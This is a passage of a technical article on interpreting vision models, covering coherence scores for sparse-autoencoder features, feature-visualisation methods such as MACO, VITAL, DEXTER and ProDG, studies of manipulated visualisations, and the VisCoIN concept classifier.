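| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| First and third | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Second and third | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.7 | | 0.95 |

The score is 0.95 / 1.7 ≈ 0.56. The fourth image has no effect because every pair that includes it has a weight of 0. Weighting avoids choosing a fixed number of top images, which would suit some features better than others.

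Pach and colleagues scored the original neurons in CLIP's last layer and the features of Matryoshka SAEs of different sizes. These SAEs learn nested groups of features, and each group can rebuild the activation.

| Units | Highest score (DINOv2) | Average score (DINOv2) | Average score (smaller CLIP model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| SAE, as many features as neurons | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
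| SAE, 4 times as many | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| SAE, 64 times as many | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Features that score about 0.9 have obviously coherent top images, such as close-ups of koalas, but the average feature is far less coherent. The largest SAE has the highest-scoring feature but the lowest average score among the SAEs. A perfect score can rest on only two images, because if no others in the dataset activate a feature, its score is the similarity of those two.

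To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Seventy-one people took part, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The published version of the paper reports 82.8% agreement between their judgements and the score. Agreement was 56.6%, close to chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when the scores differed by more than 0.8.

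The overall figure assumes that differences of every size from 0 to 0.9 are equally common, but within one SAE they are not. The scores in the SAE with four times as many features have a standard deviation of 0.19, so most pairs of its features probably differ by less than 0.3, where agreement was between 56% and 71%. The score is good at separating very coherent features from very mixed ones but much less reliable for ranking features of similar coherence. The participants also judged only how alike the images looked and did not predict which new images would activate the feature.

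### What the score depends on

The last column of the table shows that the score depends heavily on the outside encoder, since the same neurons score 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to models that represent places on Earth, explains that a feature equally active on every image scores the average similarity of the whole dataset. This average is therefore the natural baseline for the score.

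The zero point for similarity scores varies widely between encoders. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found an average similarity between images of 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another model of images and text) and 0.52 in CLIP. Even unrelated images get high similarity scores in CLIP because its vectors bunch together in one part of the space (anisotropy). Papers also use different encoders. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), for example, uses MetaCLIP, so its scores are not directly comparable with those above.

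Sparsity raises the score too. A CLIP neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so after rescaling, a typical image has an activation near the middle of the range instead of at 0. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 16 are identical and have a rescaled activation of 1. The other 984 have an activation of 0.5, and every pair except those among the 16 has a similarity of 0.01. The score is only 0.011, even though the top 16 images are identical, because the many other pairs outweigh theirs. If the other 984 images had an activation of 0, the score would be 1. The neurons' low scores therefore do not show that their top images are dissimilar, and part of the SAE's advantage comes from being inactive on most images.

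The study of Earth embeddings supports this interpretation. The original dimensions scored at the zero point, as did directions from two older methods that do not produce sparse activations. SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed during training reached 83–87% of the fully trained SAEs' score, measured from the zero point, so most of the score, at least on those data, did not require learning the directions.

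Chiaburu and colleagues found that the MonoSemanticity score, among other measures, did not correlate with their labelling test. But they divide by the number of pairs, as the formula in Pach and colleagues' preprint does, instead of by the sum of the weights. In the four-image example, this gives 0.95 / 6 ≈ 0.16. Adding 96 images that do not activate the feature lowers it to 0.95 / 4,950 ≈ 0.0002, while the correct formula gives 0.56 in both cases. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the score as Pach and colleagues finally defined it.

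Even with a good encoder and the right formula, a high score may reflect a similarity between the images that the direction ignores. Suppose a direction responds to dense grey fur, and the only close-ups of dense grey fur in the dataset show koalas. Because the encoder recognises koalas in all the images, the feature scores 0.9 and "koala" seems a safe label. Conversely, a direction for spirals might score poorly because a staircase, a snail and a galaxy have little else in common.

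Human judges face this difficulty too, because they need a rule about what counts as alike. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) inspected the image regions that activated each feature and counted the largest group with a shared meaning, excluding regions that shared only low-level visual properties. Under that rule, a feature that responds consistently to one texture would score low, even though it is not polysemantic.

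### Replacing the outside encoder

In July 2026, Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score that needs no outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE features that are active in it, counting a feature as active if its activation exceeds its own average on the training data. To score a feature, they take pairs of images in which it is active and calculate

similarity = shared features / (shared features + features active in only one image).

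This is a special case of a similarity measure that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977, so they call the result the Tversky Monosemanticity Score. Suppose a "wing" feature is active in three images:

- Image 1: wing, feathers, beak, sky
- Image 2: wing, feathers, beak, branch
- Image 3: wing, runway, engine

Images 1 and 2 share three features and differ in two, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Image 3 shares only "wing" with each of the others and differs from each in five features, so the similarity is 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for both pairs. The feature's score is the average of the three similarities, about 0.31.

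Filus and Pokuciński compared the two scores on 18 SAEs for each of DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2. CLIP's SAEs always had the highest MonoSemanticity scores, as expected from CLIP's anisotropy, while the three models were closer together on the new score. For DINOv3, where anisotropy is low, the two scores mostly ranked features similarly, with correlations above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. In some cases where the two scores disagreed, the new one was better. For example, one DINOv3 feature responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Both had MonoSemanticity scores of about 0.3, with the messier feature scoring higher, whereas their new scores were 0.12 and 0.05 respectively.

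They also tested whether the scores predict how well one can remove a concept. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier on its features, deleted the features that mattered most to a class and recorded the loss of accuracy on that class. With four features deleted, the loss correlated with the SAE's average score as follows:

| Model | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
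| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The new score has a clear advantage only for CLIP. The 18 SAEs also allowed different numbers of active features, from 10 to 64. When fewer features are active, each one tends to carry more of the information about a class, so deleting it does more damage. Sparsity could therefore explain part of the correlation with either score.

The Tversky score removes the outside encoder but relies on the SAE's other features instead. If those features are poor, or if several duplicate one another, the similarities will be misleading. The score also increases with the co-occurrence that makes top images ambiguous. A "wing" feature that is active only on birds scores well because beaks and feathers accompany the wings, and it would score just as well if it were responding to the beaks. A feature that is active on the wings of both birds and aircraft scores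 lower, although it may be the better wing detector. Filus and Pokuciński recommend also checking how much the model's own activation vectors vary across the images, which could expose features that are active together for no good reason. This check would not distinguish wings from beaks if every bird in the dataset has both.

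## How is an image optimised to activate a direction, and can it be trusted?

An optimised image might show whether a direction responds to wings or to beaks when photographs cannot, because a search over all possible images can produce a wing without a bird. Researchers call this search activation maximisation or feature visualisation, and it usually starts from random noise.

### Climbing the gradient

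The search looks for the image x that maximises

v · z(x) − λR(x).

Here z(x) is the activation vector for x, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step, a program computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to every pixel, then changes each pixel's value slightly to increase the expression.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the concept activation is 2x₁ + x₂, and the penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, weighted by λ = 0.5. The gradient of the activation minus the penalty is (2 − x₁, 1 − x₂). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the search moves to (0.2, 0.1), then to (0.38, 0.19), and settles at (2, 1). Without the penalty, the gradient would always be (2, 1), and both pixels would keep growing until they reached the brightest value allowed.

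*SALVE* (2025) uses this recipe to picture SAE features. One penalty, the sum of squared pixel values, discourages extreme values. The other, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle.

### Why the search finds noise

An unconstrained search tends to end in high-frequency noise because many tiny changes to the pixels add up. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. If changing each number by one unit altered the activation by 0.002, shifting every number by 0.01, up or down as needed, would raise the activation by about 3. Nobody would notice the change in the image, but it may raise the activation as much as a real example of the concept does. Adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly to fool a classifier, exploit the same sensitivity.

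Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed in this way, reduces the sensitivity. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) ran the search from the same starting images on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and on ordinary networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that high-frequency patterns are less common in adversarially trained networks. However, retraining a network changes the directions one wanted to picture, so most work constrains the search instead.

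### Shaking the image and fixing its frequencies

One constraint is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before every step, so that the search maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions. A speckle pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel no longer activates the direction after a shift of one pixel, but a picture of a wing still does.

Another way to reduce speckle is to search in frequency space. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues searched over these waves instead of pixels and boosted the low frequencies, so that broad shapes formed more easily than speckle. They combined this with about a dozen random transformations. Fel and colleagues report that the method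 works on older networks such as VGG but fails on modern ones. The pictures it produced for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer had, on average, much stronger high frequencies than photographs do.

Their own method, MACO, fixes every wave's magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

maximise v · z(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})) over φ,

where r is the list of fixed magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. Fine ripples can never become stronger than they are in an average photograph, so the method needs no penalty and no λ. The choice of phases is still enough to draw recognisable objects, because edges appear where the peaks of many waves line up. MACO also adds random noise and crops the image at random. It averages the gradients collected during the search into a transparency map, which fades out areas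 the search hardly used.

Fel and colleagues tested what each part contributed by removing the parts one after another and generating images for the classes of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real images of the same classes, and a lower value means they are closer. The class score is the output that the optimisation was meant to raise.

| Version | FID | Class score |
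|---|---|---|
| MACO | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| No transparency map | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also no random crops | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also no noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| 2017 Fourier method | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| The same, no transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the class score but made the pictures less natural. So the most natural picture activates the target much less than the highest-scoring image does.

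The fixed magnitudes also prevent MACO from producing some images that would correctly show what a direction responds to. For example, a large, regular pattern of thin stripes concentrates its energy in a few waves. MACO holds those waves to their average strength, so it cannot cleanly reproduce the pattern, even if the direction responds to exactly that. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a model has learned, including spurious features, may require images with an unnatural spectrum.

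MACO works for directions as well as single units, and the choice of direction can matter more than the search. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) identified the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision about each of 1,000 photographs, using either the original neurons or SAE features as the units. For each photograph, they then used MACO to make an image that activated all six units and checked whether the classifier gave it the same label.

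| Model | Same label, neurons | Same label, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

Much of the search's apparent failure on transformers came from targeting neurons. The test is lenient, though, because the search maximises the features that favour the label. In the ViT, the outputs for the new image and the photograph had an average cosine similarity of only 0.44 across all classes, so the model gave both images the same top class, but its outputs for the other classes were much less similar.

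### Matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to match a set of reference images, such as the patches that activate a unit most, instead of maximising the activation. The image's activations in several earlier layers are made to have the same distribution as those of the reference images.

The method compares two distributions by sorting their values and matching them by rank. Suppose a channel that detects dogs' eyes has activations of (6, 1, 0, 1) at four positions in a real photograph. A typical optimised image, full of repeated eyes, might have (8, 8, 7, 1). Sorting gives (6, 1, 1, 0) and (8, 8, 7, 1), and the average squared difference is 22.5. An image with (0, 1, 6, 1) would have a difference of zero, because position does not matter. Matching distributions this way discourages repetition but does not directly constrain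 where things go, which may be one reason the method struggles with complex spatial arrangements.

Reference images of a bird's beak may also contain grass, and matching all their activations would reproduce the grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target. They calculate relevance by passing the target's activation back through the network and dividing it among the units that produced it. To picture a concept direction, they start this calculation from the direction's weights.

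When images were optimised for ResNet50, CLIP recognised the intended class in 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. ResNet50 recognised nearly all of VITAL's images but only 29% of MACO's. The 29% is surprising because MACO's search raises the class score directly. It also contrasts with tests by Fel and colleagues, in which six other classifiers recognised 82–97% of the images MACO made for a different ResNet. The two papers used different networks and image sizes, so MACO's quality seems to depend heavily on the setup.

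VITAL's drawback is that its images depend on the reference images. If all the reference images show koalas, matching their features will tend to produce a koala, even if the direction responds only to grey fur. The relevance weights should reduce this effect, but they are estimates. When the top-activating images leave a question open, a VITAL image is therefore weaker evidence than the result of a pixel search would be.

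### Searching through an image generator

A generator can keep the search close to natural images without any penalty. In 2016, Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched over the input of a trained generator instead of over pixels. If G(u) is the image that the generator makes from the vector u, the objective becomes

maximise v · z(G(u)) over u.

The gradient passes back through the image model and then through the generator to u. The results are much more realistic, but Fel and colleagues object that nobody can separate the image model's contribution from the generator's. The imagined woodpecker with the red crown is an example.

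*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier under study processes the image. The search adjusts only a short list of vectors placed in front of the sentence, which influence the words BERT chooses. Choosing a word normally has no gradient because each word is either selected or not, so *DEXTER* uses an approximation that selects a single word but still lets a gradient through.

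Because the gradient was too weak after passing through so many models, Carnemolla and colleagues also trained the vectors to predict, for each blank, the word that had produced the best average activation so far. For prompts with several words, this extra target raised the average number of images that activated the intended class from 12 to 75 out of 100.

They compared DEXTER's prompts with giving Stable Diffusion only the name of the class. In 15 classes for which the classifier relies on features of the object itself, DEXTER's prompts succeeded in 88 of 100 images and the class name in 86. In 15 classes for which it relies on spurious features, such as the background, DEXTER's prompts succeeded in 63 and the class name in 43. One of these classes is "dog sled", for which none of the classifier's five most active features depicted a sled. The class name is evidently enough when the classifier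 uses the object, and the search helps mainly when the classifier uses something else. The size of the gap for spurious features is uncertain, since success varied widely between classes.

To test whether the language model or the generator biased the result, Carnemolla and colleagues started some prompts with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The search still recovered features of the correct class. This is good evidence that the starting word does not determine the result, but the test does not cover concepts that Stable Diffusion cannot draw or that have no name.

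*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the numerical text embeddings that control FLUX, a newer generator, so it is not restricted to whole words. It maximises a score called purity, which is the activation of one channel divided by the length of the whole activation vector at the same position. For an activation of (3, 4), the first channel's purity is 3/5 = 0.6. Purity is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the channel's direction, so a weak activation can still have high purity.

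The search for each channel begins at the class name whose generated image has the highest purity. One penalty encourages different images for the same channel. Another keeps the embedding close to the starting point, and without it the images lost much of their meaning. The method therefore favours concepts near a class name, and Borycki and colleagues warn that it may fail for concepts outside the generator's training data.

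ProDG also learns a rotation of the activation space, so its directions are not fixed in advance. Its training alternates between adjusting the directions to suit the generated images and adjusting the images to suit the directions, so the training itself produces part of the match between them. Any rotation, including a random one, preserves the classifier's predictions if the final layer reverses it. Borycki and colleagues call ProDG faithful to the classifier because its rotation leaves every prediction unchanged, but this does not show that the pictures are right.

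Using a generator makes the images more realistic than searching over pixels directly, but it limits the search to images the generator can produce and adds whatever usually appears with the concept. If the final activation is low, the generator may have been unable to produce the right image. Even when the activation is high, it is unclear which part of the image caused it.

### Optimising inside a diffusion model

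*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, May 2026) applied the method to directions inside a generator. It compared the original channels of one layer with the features of an existing SAE, using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on images in 50 artistic styles.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimise the compressed version directly. Optimising pixels was about ten times slower and passed the gradient through extra convolutional layers, which add checkerboard patterns. The researchers also penalise compressed values outside the range −3 to 3, which the decoder has rarely processed.

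The model was also trained on images with a certain amount of noise at each of its 1,000 time-steps. The researchers found up to three time-steps at which a feature was often among the most active, and made a separate picture for each. In one version, they mixed fresh noise into the image before every step of the search. At a time-step where the mixing weights are 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the model receives 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times random noise. This improved the pictures for some features and worsened them for others, so they ran both versions and reported the better one for each feature.

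They tuned the settings by eye on the first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features. The most important setting was the starting image. When the search began from random noise, it produced only noise for every channel and feature in that comparison. They therefore started the search from an image generated while strongly steering the model along the direction.

Starting from a steered image makes it harder to tell where the final picture came from, because steering shows how a direction changes the output rather than what activates it. In the clearest example, however, the starting image does not explain the result. The optimised pictures for SAE feature 9984 consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, but the steered images had no such pattern. The training images that activated the feature shared no object or texture, but many had a diagonal composition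 that would be easy to overlook.

The evidence for this interpretation is entirely qualitative. The researchers judged the pictures themselves and did not test the interpretation on other people or new images. They also chose settings partly by how good the pictures looked. The picture of feature 14 changed from a muddy texture to a set of cables under stronger random transformations, and the cables matched the training images. The cables may be a better picture of the feature, but the match is not independent confirmation if it helped decide the settings.

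### When the activation is higher than any real image's

The picture of the diagonal feature reached an activation of 10.6, while the highest values in normal operation were 3 to 4. Szokalski and Modrzejewski present the strong activations as support for their reading. But pictures of two original channels exceeded their normal maximums of 5 and 3.5 by a similar factor, reaching 14.3 and 11.7. Those pictures were much less coherent, and they attribute them to adversarial maxima. A high activation shows that the search succeeded, but not whether the picture is a clear example of the concept or a pattern that exploits the model.

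An image that overshoots the normal range also doesn't explain the activations within it. Diagonal strokes might take the activation from 4 to 10 while something else accounts for most of the activations between 0 and 4. A better test would stay within the normal range. One could mirror the images that activate feature 9984, which reverses their diagonals but leaves their objects and colours unchanged. If the activation falls sharply, the diagonal matters in real images too.

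### Networks built to mislead the search

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network can behave completely differently on optimised images than on photographs. They added a small classifier to Inception-V1, an older convolutional network, to detect whether the input is a photograph or an optimised image. The two are easy to tell apart because optimisation starts from noise and its images look artificial at every stage. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time.

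They then used it to switch the output of the "feather" unit. The altered unit passes on its original activation for photographs, but for optimised images it passes on the activation of another unit, such as the one for donuts. Optimising an image to activate the feather unit therefore produces a donut, although the unit does not respond to donuts in photographs. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

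A second alteration exploits overshoot and needs no classifier. Suppose no photograph raises a unit's activation above 4. A designer can add a component that outputs zero until the activation passes 4, then responds to a pattern the designer chose. The component stays off for photographs but turns on when a search pushes the activation past 4. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to make all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

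In these manipulated networks, a picture can be unrelated to a unit's normal function. To investigate whether this also happens in networks nobody has tampered with, Geirhos and colleagues used the 2017 Fourier method to make pictures of the classes in an unaltered Inception-V1. At each layer, they measured the correlation between the activations for a picture of a class and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

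The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations for an optimised "cat" were about as similar to those for photographs of pizzas as to those for photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Some difference is to be expected, because an optimised cat has no sofa or carpet behind it and its colours and textures are unusual, which would affect the early layers most. This explains the difference less convincingly in the middle layers, which other researchers have described as detecting parts of objects. The experiment covers only one network, one search method and the units of the last layer, so it doesn't show how well MACO or VITAL would do. VITAL should score better, partly because its objective is to match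 the activations of real images in earlier layers.

### How much follows from a maximum?

Geirhos and colleagues also make a mathematical argument about whether someone who knows the images that activate a unit most and least, and both activations, can predict the unit's activation for any other image.

Take an image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and two possible units:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

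Both f and g have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their optimised images are identical. But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1, so the optimised images don't show which pixel matters.

The general theorem covers much more complicated functions, including neural networks trained to fit their data. For any rule that predicts activations from the two extreme images, there is a function with the same extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range between the lowest and highest activations. This is no better than always guessing the midpoint. Stronger assumptions about the function rarely help, but reliable prediction is possible if the activation is known to change slowly enough as the image changes, or if the function is a straight line with a single input.

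This theorem is about guarantees, so it considers the worst error over all possible inputs, most of which are noise that no user would ask about. It also assumes that the user knows only the two extreme images and the general type of function. In practice, a researcher might also have several pictures from different starting points, a set of photographs with their activations, and some idea of which concepts are plausible. This additional information can still support a good prediction, but the theorem implies that the prediction relies on it. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend optimised images for forming hypotheses, though not for confirming them, and always together with other methods, such as examples from the dataset.

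### Attacks and defences

An auditor who inspected the network's architecture could detect the components that Geirhos and colleagues added. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes a manipulation that leaves the architecture unchanged. The method retrains an existing network so that a search starting from the usual noise ends at an image chosen in advance, while activations on real images stay nearly the same.

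One of their targets was a concept direction for assault rifles in CLIP, found by a difference of means. They used it in a weapon detector deliberately trained to classify assault rifles as harmless. Before the manipulation, the optimised image showed a rifle, which could have alerted an auditor to the flaw. Afterwards it showed a penguin, although the direction still perfectly separated photographs of rifles from other photographs.

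They propose looking at the top-activating images as a defence. The 100 photographs that most activated the altered direction included no penguins and largely overlapped with the original top 100. In a second network, where they had made the picture of a "wolf spider" unit resemble a Dalmatian, a Dalmatian ranked first, but the other top images were still consistent with the unit's real function. This defence requires suitable photographs, so an auditor whose dataset contains no rifles could not use it to discover that the penguin picture is misleading.

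Comparing a unit's optimised images with its top-activating images can also fail if an attacker anticipates the comparison. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) showed how to change a unit's top-activating images while keeping the network's predictions close to the original ones. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky then changed both kinds of image together in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), in networks including AlexNet and ResNet-50. Most channels in the altered layer of AlexNet ended up with the same top-activating images and the same optimised images, so comparing the two kinds would reveal no contradiction.

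Bareeva and colleagues question whether this counts as falsifying an explanation, because the attack does not explicitly preserve the network's internal activations. If a unit now responds most strongly to different photographs, its function has changed at the top of its range, and the new top images correctly show that change. But they mislead a viewer who assumes that the rest of the range follows the same pattern. Nanfack and colleagues found that the overall ranking of images by activation stayed fairly similar in one of the altered layers. An auditor who suspects that a unit responds to a particular concept should therefore measure its activation on many photographs with and without that concept, including some from the middle of the ranking.

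## How can a classifier be trained so that a generator can display its concepts?

A pixel search begins after training, when some of the concepts the model has learned may be hard to visualise. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) presents VisCoIN ("visualizable concept-based interpretable network"), a method that makes visualisation part of training. The classifier is trained so that its concept activations also control an image generator. To see what a concept represents, a user increases its activation and looks at how the generated image changes.

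VisCoIN develops an idea from two earlier classifiers that learn concepts without labels. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) introduced FLINT, which computes a few dozen concept activations from a network's hidden layers and predicts the class from them. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) introduced the other, known as FLAEM. Both include a decoder, a network that rebuilds the image from the concept activations, which forces the activations to carry information about the image. Neither uses its decoder to display concepts. FLAEM shows the images that activate a concept most strongly, and FLINT shows three such images, each with a second image made by optimising a dimmed copy of the first. VisCoIN replaces the simple decoder with a generator whose images are good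 enough to display the concepts.

### The frozen networks and the parts that learn

VisCoIN starts with two trained networks and keeps both frozen. One is an ordinary classifier, f, and the other is a generator, G, which makes images of the kind of subject that f classifies. In the main experiments, f is a ResNet50 and G is StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN.

Three small networks connect them, and only these learn. A concept extractor takes activations from three hidden layers of the ResNet50 and turns them into K concept activations, written Φ(x), none of which can be negative. A concept classifier, g, multiplies each concept activation by a weight for each class and adds up the results. A translator, Ω, turns the same concept activations into a latent vector, from which the generator makes an image:

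x̃ = G(Ω(Φ(x))).

The image x̃ is a reconstruction of the original photograph x. Parekh and colleagues used 64 concepts to classify faces in CelebA-HQ as young or old, and 256 concepts each for the 200 bird species in CUB-200 and the 196 car models in Stanford Cars. They call these images "large-scale", meaning that they have 256 by 256 pixels, unlike the tiny pictures in many earlier experiments. The term describes only the images, and the classifier is small by current standards.

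The pictures explain the concept classifier g, not the ResNet50 f that it is trained to imitate. Although g uses the ResNet50's hidden layers, it computes its decision differently. Each of its concepts corresponds to a direction in the last layer of the concept extractor, rather than in the ResNet50's activation space.

### What the training rewards

The three small networks learn together by minimising the sum of several terms. In the table, CE stands for cross-entropy, which is large when two sets of class probabilities differ. LPIPS is a perceptual distance, which compares the activations two images produce in a separate network rather than their pixels.

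| Term | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| α CE(g(x), f(x)) | The concept classifier agrees with the ResNet50 |
| ‖x̃ − x‖² + ‖x̃ − x‖₁ | The reconstruction matches the original pixel by pixel |
| β LPIPS(x̃, x) | The reconstruction looks like the original |
| γ CE(f(x̃), f(x)) | The ResNet50 gives both images the same class |
| δ ‖Φ(x)‖₁ | Few concepts are active in any one image |
| Orthogonality loss | Different concepts rely on different features |
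| ‖w − w̄‖² | The latent vector w stays near the generator's average, w̄ |

The perceptual and classification terms for the reconstruction are meant to satisfy a requirement that Parekh and colleagues call viewability, which means that the system must be able to rebuild a high-quality image from the concept activations. If the system reconstructs a photograph of a cowbird as a blur or a different bird, viewers can learn little about the photograph from changes to the reconstruction.

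Half of each training batch consists of generated images, which have no class labels. This is one reason the concept classifier learns from the ResNet50's outputs instead of the true labels. Training on labels alone gave similar accuracy on CUB-200 (78.9% compared with 79.4%), but the concepts had about half as much effect in the removal test described below.

The generator reconstructs an image from the concepts and a second set of numbers, the support representation, which comes from the same hidden layers but plays no part in the classification. Parekh and colleagues added it because they found it hard to get good reconstructions from so few concepts. StyleGAN2 takes 14 latent vectors for an image of this size, which control features ranging from coarse layout to fine texture. The support representation sets the first three vectors and the last two, and the concepts set the other nine.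 Without the support representation, the perceptual distance on CUB-200 rose from 0.545 to 0.584.

This side channel makes the pictures more viewable but limits what they can show. If a concept responds to a bird's overall posture and the coarsest vectors control posture, turning the concept up cannot change the posture in the picture. Parekh and colleagues expected most features that matter for classification to lie in the middle of the range, but a concept outside it would be misrepresented.

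### Turning one concept up

To display a concept, the user chooses a photograph in which it is active and computes all the concept activations. The user then multiplies that concept's activation by a number λ, leaves the others unchanged, and generates a new image. A multiplier of 0 removes the concept, 1 gives the ordinary reconstruction, and values above 1, up to 4, exaggerate the concept. The new image should be compared with the reconstruction at λ = 1, because comparing it with the photograph would make reconstruction errors look like effects of the concept.

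The translator is linear, so each concept moves the latent vector in a fixed way. Suppose there are two concepts with activations of 2 and 1, the translator assigns them the latent directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and the generator's average vector is (0, 0). The latent vector for the reconstruction is

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.5, 1) = (2.5, 1).

Multiplying the first activation by 4 changes the vector to (8.5, 1), and multiplying it by 0 changes it to (0.5, 1). In another photograph, where the first activation is 0.5, multiplying it by 4 moves the vector by 1.5 units instead of 6. If the activation is 0, multiplying it has no effect, so the procedure can exaggerate or remove a concept but cannot add one that the model has not detected.

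In one example, increasing a concept that matters for the bronzed cowbird enlarged the bird's red eye. The researchers named the concept "red eye" after looking at such changes. They also subtracted one image from the other to show where the change occurred. This works well for a feature that gets brighter, but a concept that makes feathers blacker lowers the pixel values, so the subtraction has to be reversed or show only the size of the change.

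Large multipliers push the latent vector far from the average, where the generator's images become unreliable. Parekh and colleagues judged by eye that multipliers up to 3 or 4 gave consistent changes. They also note that a straight line through the latent space may not be the best path for changing one feature.

Even a modest multiplier can change more than one feature. A concept for old faces increased both "eye squint" and "beard". This may be because the translator learns from reconstruction. If squinting faces in the training set often have beards and no other concept represents beards, adding some beard whenever the squint concept is active makes the average reconstruction more accurate. The beard would then appear in the picture even if it had no effect on the concept's activation. This is the difference described earlier between detecting a concept and writing it, except that here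 the writing happens in the generator's latent space. Running the concept extractor on faces with a beard but no squint, and on faces with a squint but no beard, could show which features the concept responds to.

### Choosing which concepts to show

VisCoIN uses FLINT's relevance score to show a user which of the 256 concepts mattered to a prediction. It reduces each concept's activation, a 3 by 3 map, to its largest value and multiplies that value by the concept's weight for the predicted class. This gives the concept's contribution to the class score. VisCoIN then divides each contribution by the largest absolute contribution.

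| Concept | Pooled activation | Class weight | Contribution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Concept A supports the prediction and concept B counts against it. A concept's relevance for a class is its average relevance over all the images that the model assigns to that class. Most published examples show concepts whose relevance for the class exceeds 0.5.

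On CUB-200, an average of 6.1 concepts per class pass that threshold, compared with 3.4 for FLINT. At a threshold of 0.2, the averages are 27.1 and 10.2. FLINT has a training term that concentrates activation in a few concepts, while Parekh and colleagues gave priority to reconstruction. As a result, a few pictures show only part of the evidence for a prediction. When the concept classifier could use only the eight most active concepts in each image, its accuracy on CUB-200 fell from 79% to 42%, and it needed 64 concepts to reach 76%.

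### Accuracy and reconstruction

For the comparison, the researchers gave FLINT the same frozen ResNet50 and the same number of concepts. They left FLAEM mostly at its default settings, with a different base classifier, so the comparison with FLINT is better controlled. Lower values are better for both pixel error and FID.

| Dataset | Measure | FLINT | FLAEM | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Accuracy | 87.25% | 88.18% | 87.71% |
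| | Pixel error | 0.051 | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| | FID | 30.45 | 39.73 | 8.55 |
| CUB-200 | Accuracy | 77.2% | 51.76% | 79.44% |
| | Pixel error | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.161 |
| | FID | 53.16 | 51.15 | 15.85 |
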